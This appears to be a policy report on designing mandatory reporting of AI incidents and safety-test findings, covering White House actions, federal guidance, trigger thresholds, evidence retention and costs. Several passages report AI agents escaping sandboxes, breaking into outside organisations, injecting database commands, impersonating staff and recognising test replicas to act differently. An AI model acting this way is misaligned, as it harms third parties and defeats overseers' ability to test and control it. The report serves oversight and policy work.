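The White House became more active in the autumn. On September 14, Trump wrote on social media that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX", but on September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI executives. Fischer and Presta list OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia among the signatories and describe a commitment to four layers of controls and audits. The accord is voluntary, though Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Trump has called it "morally binding".

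The October 9 statement used much stronger language. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Super Intelligence Force, the new White House AI task force, declared that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. The task force's four leaders also warned companies that "delayed notification" and inadequate corrective action would "not be tolerated". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported the story.

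According to Aydogan, who relays the Axios report, the task force called reporting a national security obligation and not a voluntary step. A private company's duty to report normally comes from a statute, a regulation authorised by statute, a court order or a contract. Citing national security does not by itself give officials the power to impose such a duty. Aydogan mentions no statute and adds that the task force's statement specified no enforcement mechanism or penalty.

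Later events also indicate that the October statement probably created no legal duty that a court would enforce. Six days after the statement, the task force held its first official meeting, and a White House account mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules. On November 30, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report AI breakouts.

The administration could create a reporting requirement by issuing a new order under the Defense Production Act, as Biden did, or by writing reporting terms into federal contracts. Either route would be open to challenge or have limited reach, but companies would have written terms and know the consequences of breaking them.

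Companies still have reason to comply, because staying on good terms with the White House could help them release their next models without trouble. Politico's July article mentions recent White House clampdowns on advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic over possible security risks. This pressure could produce reports quickly, but it would work best on companies that depend on the government's goodwill, and they would have to guess which events officials care about.

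The statement's scope is also unclear. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes it as an instruction to report and immediately remedy "rogue behavior". Larch's biology result involved no rogue behaviour, because the model did what its testers asked. Even a binding version of the statement might therefore not cover one of the most serious kinds of test finding.

### The reporting protocol

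At its October 15 meeting, the task force assigned Emil Michael, Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering and one of its vice chairs, to design a reporting process. The process is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. Jailbreaks are relevant here because developers and outside testers often discover them in safety tests. A dangerous capability could count among the "other problems", but this description doesn't guarantee that.

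The meeting also started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for the task force to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. No protocol seems to have been made public by early December. In their November 30 article, Fischer and Presta describe companies as still deciding how, when and what to report, which suggests that Michael's system was not yet constraining them.

The October statement does not define "immediately," so the protocol will have to. The word could mean within an hour of an alert or after a two-week investigation. Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police about its model's false tip, and it is unclear from the statement whether that would now be too slow.

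### The voluntary guidance of October 16

A day after the meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their guidance on incidents in the training and evaluation of AI agents. It sets out ten practices in five stages, from preparation to reporting. For the reporting stage, it advises organisations to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

The guidance creates channels for reporting control incidents and near misses to the three agencies, Hoefer explains. It also asks companies to keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did and analyse the root cause, which would make their reports useful. Companies should also strengthen their controls before letting the agents resume. If OpenAI had fully followed these steps after its agents took over an internal service on July 5, it might have understood the problem before the tests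 restarted two days later.

All of this guidance is voluntary, so a company can ignore the advice on notifying the government without breaking any rule. There is also no common severity scale yet. NIST, NSA and CISA advise each organisation to set its own criteria and scoring for incidents and near misses, and they list incident severity scores as an area for future work. Two companies could therefore rate the same escape differently, and only one might notify the government.

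The guidance is still the most developed federal text on the subject. A mandatory rule could use the same definitions if it added a separate trigger for dangerous capabilities.

### The December deadlines

On December 3, 2026, the White House announced deadlines for putting the September accord into practice. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

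Auditors could make reporting more reliable by checking whether a company investigates its test results and follows its own procedures. But agreeing to hire an auditor does not commit a company to telling the government about a finding. If Larch's developer discovered the model's biological abilities in March, an auditor might not look at that test until much later, and might then report only to the company. How much audits help with real-time reporting will depend on how often the auditors look and whom they must tell.

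The federal government can also test models for dangerous abilities itself. In June 2026, the administration announced plans to expand federal testing of advanced models before wide release. Such tests could reveal a result like Larch's without a report from the developer. They would help little with a model that the company never submits, and they would miss behaviour that appears only in the company's own use.

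### What developers propose

The companies' recent conduct has given them reason to accept some kind of rule. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

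OpenAI's admission essentially supports requiring a short first notice with details to follow, as Moran's bill would. The industry's formal position is more cautious. The Frontier Model Forum would keep the sharing of early test results and most near misses voluntary.

The most ambitious proposal from a developer comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, outlines legislation for frontier developers that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

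These main elements do not include a deadline for reporting individual test findings. Some of them could still reveal findings sooner than a system card would. Evaluators inside Larch's company might see the biology result on the day it arrived, and the risk assessment would presumably have to cover it. The government would learn of it promptly only if the law required the evaluators or the company to pass it on. Such a requirement would be a small but important addition to the plan, because officials can hardly use a power to block risky training if they don't know which training is risky.

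In other respects, Amodei's plan goes well beyond a reporting duty, because it could stop or delay a company's work. That makes it harder to pass. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to their own advantage. This objection has some merit for waiting periods and outside testing, which could badly hurt a small rival, but much less for a duty to report serious findings, which would give Anthropic little obvious advantage over its competitors.

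## What would a reporting rule for test findings have to specify?

No government has yet tried a rule that would make Larch's developer report its biology result within days. Moran's bill comes closest, but it leaves many of the details to the Commerce Department. A rule has to specify which organisations it covers, which findings trigger a report, when the reporting deadline starts to run, what the reports contain, what evidence companies keep, who investigates, and how other developers hear about the problem. Researchers have been working on these choices since at least 2024.

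### Two kinds of proposal

The early proposals dealt mainly with a model's capabilities, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Noam Kolt and colleagues suggested in 2024 that developers report safety-critical information to people in government, industry and civil society. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's summary of their paper, describes a voluntary route and a regulatory one. Under the voluntary route, a developer would make an upfront payment, like a bond, and get it back in instalments as long as it took part in good faith. A company that never joined would have no money at stake, so the bond would have little effect on the developers most likely to stay silent. The regulatory route would make reporting part of a broader law, supported by government resources and legal protection for companies that report.

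In the same year, Joe O'Brien and colleagues proposed a clearinghouse in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. Developers and others who found evidence of a dangerous capability would send it to the clearinghouse, whose staff would pass the important reports to the agencies and companies best placed to respond. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, made a simpler proposal in *TIME* that a developer should tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, as measured by its own safety plan.

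Writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2024, Thomas Woodside wanted Congress to turn the reporting provision of Biden's executive order into law. He pointed out that the order left it unclear whether companies had to run safety tests or only report the results of tests they chose to run. Any rule about test findings has the same problem, since a developer that doesn't test has nothing to report.

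The GovAI brief of September 2026 is about incidents. Its author, Zaheed Kara, starts from the year's break-ins and argues that existing laws do not reliably get such events reported, independently investigated or used to improve safety elsewhere. Kara makes seven recommendations:

1. Make companies report near misses as well as incidents.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
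3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to establish whose agent did something.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbors, so that companies have a reason to report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix a failure, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

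Every item on GovAI's list concerns something that went wrong or nearly did. Larch's biology result doesn't fit that description, so a rule based only on the list could miss it. The 2024 proposals would cover that result, but they could miss a mediocre model that escapes from a badly built sandbox. A rule for test findings therefore needs one trigger for capabilities and another for incidents and near misses.

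### Who has to report

The simplest choice is to cover the developers that existing laws cover, using those laws' thresholds for computing power and revenue. This keeps the number of companies small, but it leaves out some of the people most likely to see a problem first.

A reporting rule would have to specify whether it covers outside testers as well as developers. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes an October episode in which the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave frontier agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. They probed for hidden pages, tried to inject commands into its database and impersonated Epoch staff by name. Both organisations published accounts, though no regulator required them to. A rule that applied only to developers would not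 have required Trajectory to report, even though it ran the test.

A law could put the reporting duty directly on evaluators, but that would bring in firms with few staff and often produce two reports of one event. Or it could treat whatever a hired evaluator knows as known to the developer. The developer would then have to require prompt notice in its contracts with evaluators, and could not claim ignorance if an outside lab was slow to share a result. The second option seems better for commissioned tests, but it does not cover researchers who test a public model without a contract.

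It is harder to decide who should have to report findings about models below the frontier. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, consider one event of June 2026 even more concerning than OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models which anyone can download and run locally could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads between devices. A rule covering only frontier developers would not have required a report, because none of them made the finding. But extending the duty to everyone who builds or modifies a model would cover a huge number of people, most of whom have no safety team. A first law could probably go no further, sensibly, than requiring reports from frontier developers and letting any researcher report voluntarily. O'Brien's clearinghouse would have accepted both compulsory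 and voluntary reports.

The law also has to specify which stages of a model's life it covers. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), a plan for national security incidents, covers only the period after deployment. This limit spares the regulator reports of experimental mishaps, but it would exclude Larch's biology test and its break-in to the replica power grid. GovAI's wider scope is much easier to defend after the incidents of 2026, most of which began in tests or other internal work.

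### What should trigger a report

Drafters could tie the reporting requirement to a score on a named test. The threshold would be clear to everyone, but the law would soon be out of date because developers would stop using the test.

Kokotajlo and Ball would use the thresholds in each company's own safety plan. This spares legislators from choosing numbers, but it also rewards a company for setting its thresholds high or describing them so loosely that no result clearly crosses them.

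A third approach is to describe the dangerous ability in words, as Moran's bill does with material help in building a weapon. The description stays valid when the tests change, but the developer, at least initially, still has to decide whether a particular result fits it.

Arnold and Llerena would go further and cover the information most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected results, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. This would include findings that legislators had not thought to list. It is also the vaguest option, so they would keep its reporting requirements light, require more onerous disclosures only for narrow categories, and let an agency adjust the scope by regulation.

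The EU's Code of Practice falls between the Frontier Model Forum's voluntary approach to reporting near misses and GovAI's compulsory one. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the Code defines a near miss but requires providers to report one only if they judge that it has materially undermined the case for the model's safety. A near miss would therefore reach the AI Office most quickly through an update to a safety document, not an incident report.

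US officials have already moved towards a wider trigger. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop in May, divided incidents into attacks on AI systems and cases where an AI system's use or malfunction "caused harm". An agent that escaped from a test without hurting anyone would have fitted neither category well. The definition of a control incident that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October covers such an escape.

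### Why test results make poor triggers

Even a well-worded trigger has to work with results that are hard to compare. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, notes that companies' published reports are inconsistent in the details they give. Two developers could both report that experts had found a model "not significantly helpful" with a pathogen, when one had asked thirty specialists to work with the model for a week and the other had asked three to read its answers for an afternoon. A rule that relied only on the conclusion would treat these results as equal. STREAM calls for companies to give enough detail for a third party to understand and interpret the result, and a reporting form could require the same.

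A second difficulty is that results depend on how hard the testers try. Larch broke into the replica power grid in three of ten attempts. Suppose its chance of success is 30% each time and the attempts are independent. A company that makes one attempt then has a 70% chance of having no break-in to report, while a company that makes ten attempts with the same model has only about a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰). Better tools, more computing time and a version of the model without refusal training widen the gap.

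A law could require a minimum testing effort, such as a set number of attempts, and the EU's Code already calls for results from a model whose capabilities have been fully elicited. But fixed numbers go out of date, and a company can meet them with a weak test. Requiring every report to state the number of attempts, the tools used and the safeguards in place would be more durable. This would not help when a test finds nothing, because that test produces no report.

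Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects a test. When Trajectory redirected its agents to a local copy of Epoch's website, they twice worked out that it was a copy and found their way back to the live site. A model that can tell a replica from the real site could also behave well in the replica and badly elsewhere, in which case a clean test result means little. Conversely, some alarming conduct in tests may come from a model that thinks nothing is at stake. Anthropic's models broke into real companies in the spring partly because they had explained away the evidence that the systems were real.

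Neither possibility is a reason to ignore test results. A rule could require companies to report, as a separate finding, any evidence that a model recognised a test and changed its behaviour as a result. This would be hard to apply if the only evidence was a stray remark in the model's reasoning, but officials would know which of a company's reassuring results to distrust.

### How many reports would arrive?

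Because test results are uncertain, any trigger will flag some harmless findings and miss some dangerous ones, and these errors can be large.

Suppose ten developers each run 24 safety tests a week, which makes 12,480 a year, and 1% of the tests reveal a serious danger. That gives about 125 dangerous results and 12,355 harmless ones. Let *N* be the number of tests, *p* the share that reveal a danger, *s* the share of dangers the trigger catches, and *f* the share of harmless results it wrongly flags. Then:

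Number of reports = *N* × [*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

Share of reports that are real = (*p* × *s*) ÷ [*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

A loose trigger might cover any result that could indicate a serious danger. A strict one might require a second test to confirm it.

| | Loose trigger | Strict trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers caught (*s*) | 90% | 70% |
| Harmless results flagged (*f*) | 5% | 0.5% |
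| Real dangers reported | 112 | 87 |
| False alarms | 618 | 62 |
| Total reports | 730 | 149 |
| Share that are real | 15% | 59% |
| Dangers missed | 12 | 37 |

Most of the loose trigger's alarms are false, even though it flags only one harmless result in 20, because harmless results are so much more common than dangerous ones. Moving from the strict trigger to the loose one finds 25 more dangers and adds 556 false alarms, or about 22 for each extra danger. That is clearly worthwhile if an official can dismiss a false alarm in ten minutes, but it may not be if each one occupies a team of engineers for a week.

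The result also depends heavily on the assumption that 1% of tests reveal a serious danger, and nobody knows the true rate. If it were one in a thousand, the loose trigger would still produce about 635 reports a year, but only 11 would identify a serious danger. Officials might soon stop reading carefully. The Frontier Model Forum's worry about burying serious signals is therefore reasonable, although it is a stronger argument against requiring one heavy procedure for every finding than against compulsory reporting.

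Severity tiers reduce the problem by requiring less work to report findings that look less serious. In the example, a result that met the strict trigger would require a full report within days, while one that met only the loose trigger would get a line or two in a monthly list. If every result that meets the strict trigger also meets the loose one, regulators would receive 149 full reports and 581 short entries a year. The short entries would include 25 of the 37 dangers that the strict trigger misses.

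Suppose an official needs eight hours for a full report and half an hour for a short entry. The tiered system would take about 1,480 hours a year, compared with 5,840 if all 730 findings needed a full report. In theory, officials would do a quarter of the work and miss no more dangers, but they might skim past some of the 25 real dangers in a list where 96% of the entries are harmless. They would need the power to request a full report on any entry, and someone would have to look for patterns, such as the same mild result at three companies.

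A developer could abuse the tiers by putting an embarrassing finding in the lower one. Facts are harder to misrepresent than judgements, so the upper tier could include any finding in which an agent reached an outside system, or any result that led the company to pause work on a model. An auditor could also check a random sample of the lower tier.

The rule would also have to specify how to count repeated failures. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, ask whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. For test findings, it would be sensible to let a developer group repeats into one report that states how often the failure occurred, since the frequency is worth knowing. Otherwise, a fault that turns up in 400 test runs would fill both tiers with duplicate reports.

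The monthly list could also include the routine information that officials need about internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) favours a separate periodic report over a section in the system card, because the risks continue whether or not a company is releasing anything. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) suggests that such a report describe the means, motive and opportunity that misbehaving models and malicious insiders would each have to cause harm. An official who already knew that Larch could edit the company's code would understand much faster why a new finding about its deceptiveness mattered.

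### When the clock starts

A reporting deadline could start at more points for a test finding than for an incident, because a company often needs weeks to decide what a result means.

Suppose an automated hacking test of Larch ends on May 3. An engineer reads the alarming score on May 6, a second test confirms it on May 17, and the company's safety committee declares it serious on June 10. Under a five-day deadline, the report could be due on May 8, May 11, May 22 or June 15.

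Starting the reporting period on May 3 would punish a company for a score that nobody had read. Starting it on June 10 would let the committee control the deadline by choosing when to meet. Starting it on May 17 would allow for the fact that some alarming scores come from faulty tests, but it would give the company a reason to put off the second test. The best rule would probably start the period when staff have facts that support a reasonable belief, as in Illinois's law. It would also require the company to report an alarming result as unresolved if it has not explained the result within 14 days of reading it. Larch's score would then be due by May 20 even if nobody had repeated the test.

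The reporting period should be able to start with a staff observation as well as an automated alert. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents. If the period could start only with an alert, companies would have an incentive to have fewer alerts.

The length of the deadline should depend on what the government plans to do with the report. In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, Healey (2026) makes this argument about cybersecurity, where governments have adopted many overlapping rules without first deciding which decisions the information should inform. If the purpose is to warn a company that an agent is inside its network, a report is of little use after a day. If officials want to prepare for a model that will be released in two months, a week is usually soon enough. Reports used for research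 into common causes can take longer.

Several proposals scale the deadline in this way. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests 24 hours for the most severe incidents and up to 15 days for the mildest. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* describes the five stages of SAFE, a proposed framework for incidents involving AI agents. A company would notify the affected organisation immediately, notify exposed customers within 72 hours, and file a confidential report within four business days. It would then publish preliminary findings after 30 days and an account of the repairs after 90. These stages suit a break-in, but a capability finding such as Larch's biology result would need a separate schedule, because it has no victim to notify and may be too dangerous to publish after 30 days.

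### What the reports contain

A first report has to be short enough to write while engineers are still investigating. A page might be enough to identify the model, describe the test result, give the dates, and state who has access to the model and whether the company has restricted it. The company should label each date as known, estimated or unknown, an approach that Sidhu and colleagues discuss, so that investigators don't mistake a guess for a fact.

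Proposals differ more over how to report causes. According to Sidhu and colleagues, under the European Commission's draft form companies need only say what went wrong and the likely cause, and can leave definite answers to later reports. The OECD and CSET frameworks use detailed categories from the start. These make reports easier to compare, but early answers are often wrong, as Anthropic's first explanation of its break-ins turned out to be. Open questions avoid false precision, but a company can answer them with a sentence that contains almost no information. The Commission's approach is better for a first report as long as the follow-up is compulsory.

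The follow-up should let an official judge how worrying the finding really is. Arnold and Llerena list questions about the Hugging Face breach that would also suit other findings:

- How strong was the sandbox?
- Did the instructions put heavy pressure on the model to succeed at any cost?
- How did its safeguards differ from those on public models?
- Had staff seen anything similar before?
- How much time and effort did it take to regain control?

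The answers can change what an event means. Trajectory's agents looked alarming, but they had been instructed never to stop, so the episode is weaker evidence of how the same models would behave under ordinary instructions. For a capability finding, the report should also describe the test in the kind of detail STREAM calls for.

A regulator needs a way to respond to an inadequate report. Fischer and Presta note that the EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation, which California's emergency office has no express power to do.

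### What evidence companies keep

Investigators can answer these questions only if the records still exist. Anthropic found its January break-in in August because it had kept the transcripts. If it had deleted test records after 90 days, the evidence would have disappeared in April, and the affected organisation might never have known.

GovAI recommends that the law specify what data developers must preserve. The SAFE proposal offers a starting point. According to TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines*, the proposal is backed by more than 120 organisations and names nine categories of evidence, including prompts, the agent's steps, its tool use, its permissions and any human approvals. TinyFish objects that with such a list, nobody would see an event that leaves no trace in the listed categories. That is a good reason to let the regulator add categories, but not to do without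 a list. Without one, each company would decide what to keep, and a company that expects trouble might keep very little.

The main decision is whether to store all records or only those around a reportable event. Storing everything is expensive and raises privacy problems. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes recover personal information from logs even after a company has tried to anonymise them. Storing only the records around an event requires the company to notice the event first, which companies failed to do in several cases in 2026. A reasonable compromise would be to keep complete records of safety tests for a year or more, because they usually contain little customer data, and records of ordinary customer use for shorter periods.

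A company's internal records are of limited use if nobody knows which company to ask. Hugging Face spent days investigating an attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. GovAI therefore wants more reliable attribution. Developers could, for example, attach an identifier to their agents' internet traffic or keep a register of the network addresses their tests use. An agent that escapes its sandbox may also escape the system that labels its traffic, so a register would probably be more dependable. Neither measure would have prevented the breach, but either might have helped Hugging Face find the right people to call on the first day.

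### Who investigates

The company knows its own systems best and can start immediately, but it also has the most to lose from an unflattering answer. Although Anthropic corrected its lenient first account, a law can't assume that every developer will do the same.

Companies can instead invite an outside evaluator, as OpenAI and Anthropic both invited METR. GovAI agrees that the voluntary investigations of 2026 produced concrete lessons, but adds that their limited scope left important questions unanswered. The company decides whether to invite anyone and negotiates what the evaluator may see. Few organisations have the necessary skills, and some of them test models for the same companies, so an evaluator might have to investigate a failure that its own earlier tests missed.

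GovAI would make independent investigation compulsory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. A government agency could investigate, with the power to demand records and interview staff. The agency would have the clearest authority, but it could take years to hire enough people who understand frontier models. Alternatively, the agency could choose and direct an outside investigator paid by the developer. This would be quicker to set up and would prevent the developer from choosing its own investigator. Arnold and Llerena also consider third-party auditors well placed to gather the facts, but they want government to have its own investigative powers.

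"Sufficiently serious" needs a definition, because each investigation could occupy skilled people for weeks. A break-in at another organisation should qualify, and so should an escape that the developer did not notice for a month. The false police tip probably should not, because Anthropic's records and the department's account already explain most of it. A capability finding, such as Larch's biology result, involves no accident to reconstruct, so the useful response is for another team to repeat the test. An agency with its own testers could do this within days of the first report if the developer gave it access to the same version of the model.

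### How lessons reach other developers

OpenAI's public disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for break-ins of its own. Under a confidential reporting system, the news might have reached only an official, and Anthropic might have kept running its misconfigured tests. A rule that keeps reports secret therefore needs another way to warn other developers.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have an agreement to share safety information. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, says the agreement covers flaws that could compromise safety or security, threats from people trying to gain unauthorised access to models, and capabilities of concern. That is close to what a good rule would require, but the Institute found the details of how members use the agreement unclear, and developers outside the Forum get nothing from it.

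A regulator could issue its own alerts. An alert about a misconfigured sandbox need only describe the fault and how to check for it, without naming the company. Anonymous alerts work less well for capability findings, because a notice that an unnamed model can do something dangerous may not give other developers anything to check. Such a notice would be more useful to the people who have to defend against that capability. CSET suggested in 2024 that Congress could require developers to offer a model with sophisticated hacking abilities first to the defenders of critical infrastructure.

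Single alerts also don't reveal patterns. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that financial regulators in some countries already require firms to combine their incident records and look for common root causes. An AI regulator could do this across companies and might find, for instance, that most escapes begin with the same kind of network fault, a pattern no single developer would have enough cases to see.

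National systems will not be enough if the next useful report goes to another country's government. Arnold and Llerena point out that the EU's AI Act allows its authorities to exchange confidential information with countries that have signed suitable agreements. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot on October 28 at a virtual leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland. He wanted lessons from serious incidents to reach beyond one country or company. The pilot will need US support to matter much, since most frontier developers are in the United States.

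Under GovAI's last recommendation, the developer that filed the report would also have to write a plan to fix the failure, and the regulator would check that the developer carried it out. Asking OpenAI for evidence that its early July fixes worked, before hacking tests resumed, would have given a regulator a better chance of preventing the Hugging Face breach than a prompt report alone.

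## What would reporting cost, and who would bear it?

Filling in a report is probably the cheapest part of a reporting rule. A developer also has to keep records, monitor its models well enough to notice a finding, and take safety staff off other work to explain it. Officials' questions may delay a release, and the government has to pay people to read the reports. Two federal agencies published cost estimates for reporting rules in 2024, but only one of those rules covered test findings.

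### The official estimates

The Commerce Department estimated that its reporting rule would take companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. It expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies (Federal Register, 2024). If it covered 15, each would need about 333 hours a year, which comes to $50,000 at $150 an hour. Reporting test results would account for only part of that, because the estimate also includes reports on large computing clusters.

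The department counted the time companies would spend answering its questions, but not the cost of running the tests. CSET defended that approach in 2024, arguing that the burden would be minimal because companies were probably running such tests already, and that the government should know about any company that wasn't.

The other estimate is much more detailed, but it covers only cyber incidents and ransom payments, not dangerous safety test results such as Larch's biology result. It comes from CISA, the federal civilian cybersecurity agency, which is writing the rules for the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Organisations in sectors such as energy, finance and health will have to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24.

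CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024) puts the total cost at $2.6 billion from 2023 to 2033, with industry paying $1.4 billion and the government $1.2 billion. CISA expected 316,244 organisations to file 210,525 reports. It assumed that an incident report takes three hours and a supplementary report seven and a half, at $86.29 an hour.

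| Cost to industry | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what the rule requires | $1,056 million | 73% |
| Keeping data and records | $306 million | 21% |
| Preparing reports | $79 million | 5% |
| Help-desk calls and enforcement | $4 million | Under 1% |

Learning the rule costs so much because so many organisations have to do it. CISA assumed that 12.9 million organisations would each spend about 17 minutes finding out that the rule did not apply to them, at a combined cost of $432 million. A rule for a dozen AI developers would avoid nearly all of that cost. Record-keeping costs are more relevant to AI because they depend on how much data each event produces.

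CISA also warned that it had no truly comparable programme to learn from, and gave a range of $1.2 billion to $3.2 billion for industry's costs.

The CIRCIA rule is not final, more than four years after Congress passed the law. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA missed its October 2025 deadline and sent the final rule to the White House on October 1, 2026, where it was still pending on November 10. Many commenters had asked for a narrower scope, less burden and a closer fit with other federal reporting rules. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that CISA held more town halls in June. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, a law firm's October alert, notes that the final text is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how far CISA has reduced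 the burden. An AI reporting law that left its details to an agency could be delayed in the same way.

### Ten developers and 730 reports

If each report takes 40 staff hours at $150 an hour, it costs $6,000. Ten developers would together pay about $0.9 million a year under a strict trigger that produced 149 reports in total, and about $4.4 million under a loose one that produced 730.

Forty hours per report is more than 13 times what CISA assumed for an incident report, but a developer would have to explain the test, the safeguards and what the result means. The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours would cover 125 such reports. Severity tiers would keep the cost down even with a loose trigger. Filing 149 full reports and 581 short, one-hour entries would cost about $1 million.

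These sums are tiny for the largest companies. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic needs about 34 minutes to bring in $4.4 million, the yearly cost of 730 reports for all ten developers.

If an official spends 20 hours on each report, including follow-up questions, 730 reports take 14,600 hours, which is a year's work for about eight officials. Two officials would be enough for 149 reports.

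One of the compromises behind SB 53 looks poor given these costs. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators answered opponents' concerns partly by limiting some categories of critical safety incident to events that cause actual harm. That change is a large part of why companies do not have to report dangerous near misses. If a report costs anything like $6,000, the change saved companies very little in paperwork. They may have cared more about legal risk and publicity.

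### What the sum leaves out

CISA assumed that a cyber incident produces four terabytes of data, which cost $1,000 a year to store. If the ten developers ran 12,480 safety tests a year and each test produced that much data, storing one year's test records would cost about $12.5 million for every year the companies kept them, nearly three times the cost of writing 730 reports. The true figure is probably much lower, because test transcripts are mostly text.

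Monitoring could cost at least as much. Keeping one person on watch around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, which at $150 an hour is $1.3 million for each developer and $13 million for all ten. Software can do most of the watching, but somebody has to respond to the alerts. It is hard to attribute all of this cost to a reporting rule, though, because after the break-ins of 2026, a company that tests hacking agents should be watching them whether or not it has to report anything.

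In an emergency, the few people who understand a finding are often the people trying to contain it, so pricing their time at $150 an hour leaves out the value of the work they would put off to write a report. On July 5, OpenAI's responders were shutting down an internal service that its agents had taken over. A 40-hour report due within five days would have occupied one of them for a full working week. A two-hour notice, with the other 38 hours of work due later, would cost the same but interfere much less with the response.

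**Delayed releases.** Officials might ask a company to delay a model after reading its report, or a cautious company might wait for their reply, even though a duty to report does not itself require a delay. Suppose a new model would add 5% to Anthropic's revenue. A one-week delay would then hold up about $65 million in revenue, roughly 15 times what all ten developers would spend in a year writing 730 reports. Some customers would buy later, while others would go to a competitor.

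This may explain why a company would worry more about what officials do with a report than about the work of writing it. But only delay beyond what the company would have chosen anyway counts as a burden of the law. OpenAI slowed down Astra and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without any reporting duty, and when a finding is serious enough, the public should want a delay.

**Duplicate reports.** In 2024, CISA counted more than three dozen federal requirements to report cyber incidents, not counting state laws. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule into existing requirements. AI developers could face a smaller version of this duplication. If a developer had to adapt every report for four more governments,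 at ten hours each, the $4.4 million cost would double to $8.8 million. An AI law could copy the exemption in CISA's proposal, which would let an organisation skip its report if it had already given substantially similar information to another federal agency in time and the two agencies had an agreement.

Eight officials at the agency could read the reports but do little else. CISA expected to need $115.9 million a year for CIRCIA, to cover analysis, early warnings, computer systems, enforcement and a help desk. That is about $4,400 for each report it expected. At the same rate, 730 AI reports would cost $3.2 million a year. This is probably too low, because CISA found that much of its cost would not depend on how many organisations the rule covered.

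An AI office that wanted to repeat a developer's tests would also need computing power and skilled testers, whom developers can pay far more than it could. Hiring can be slow even for an established agency. *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reported in September that CISA was close to filling hundreds of critical posts but had not yet done so, while it was still finishing the CIRCIA rule. Taxpayers would pay for the office unless the law charged developers a fee.

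### Do fixed costs favour large companies?

David Sacks has criticized Dario Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture." This is a version of an old objection that established companies can support a rule because they can easily afford to comply with it and their smaller rivals cannot.

Reporting could plausibly burden small companies more than large ones, because many of the costs are fixed. The $1.3 million for round-the-clock monitoring is about 0.002% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 6.6% for a start-up that earns $20 million a year. Legal advice and reporting procedures also cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. Writing the reports would be less of a problem, because a company that runs fewer tests will usually have fewer findings to report.

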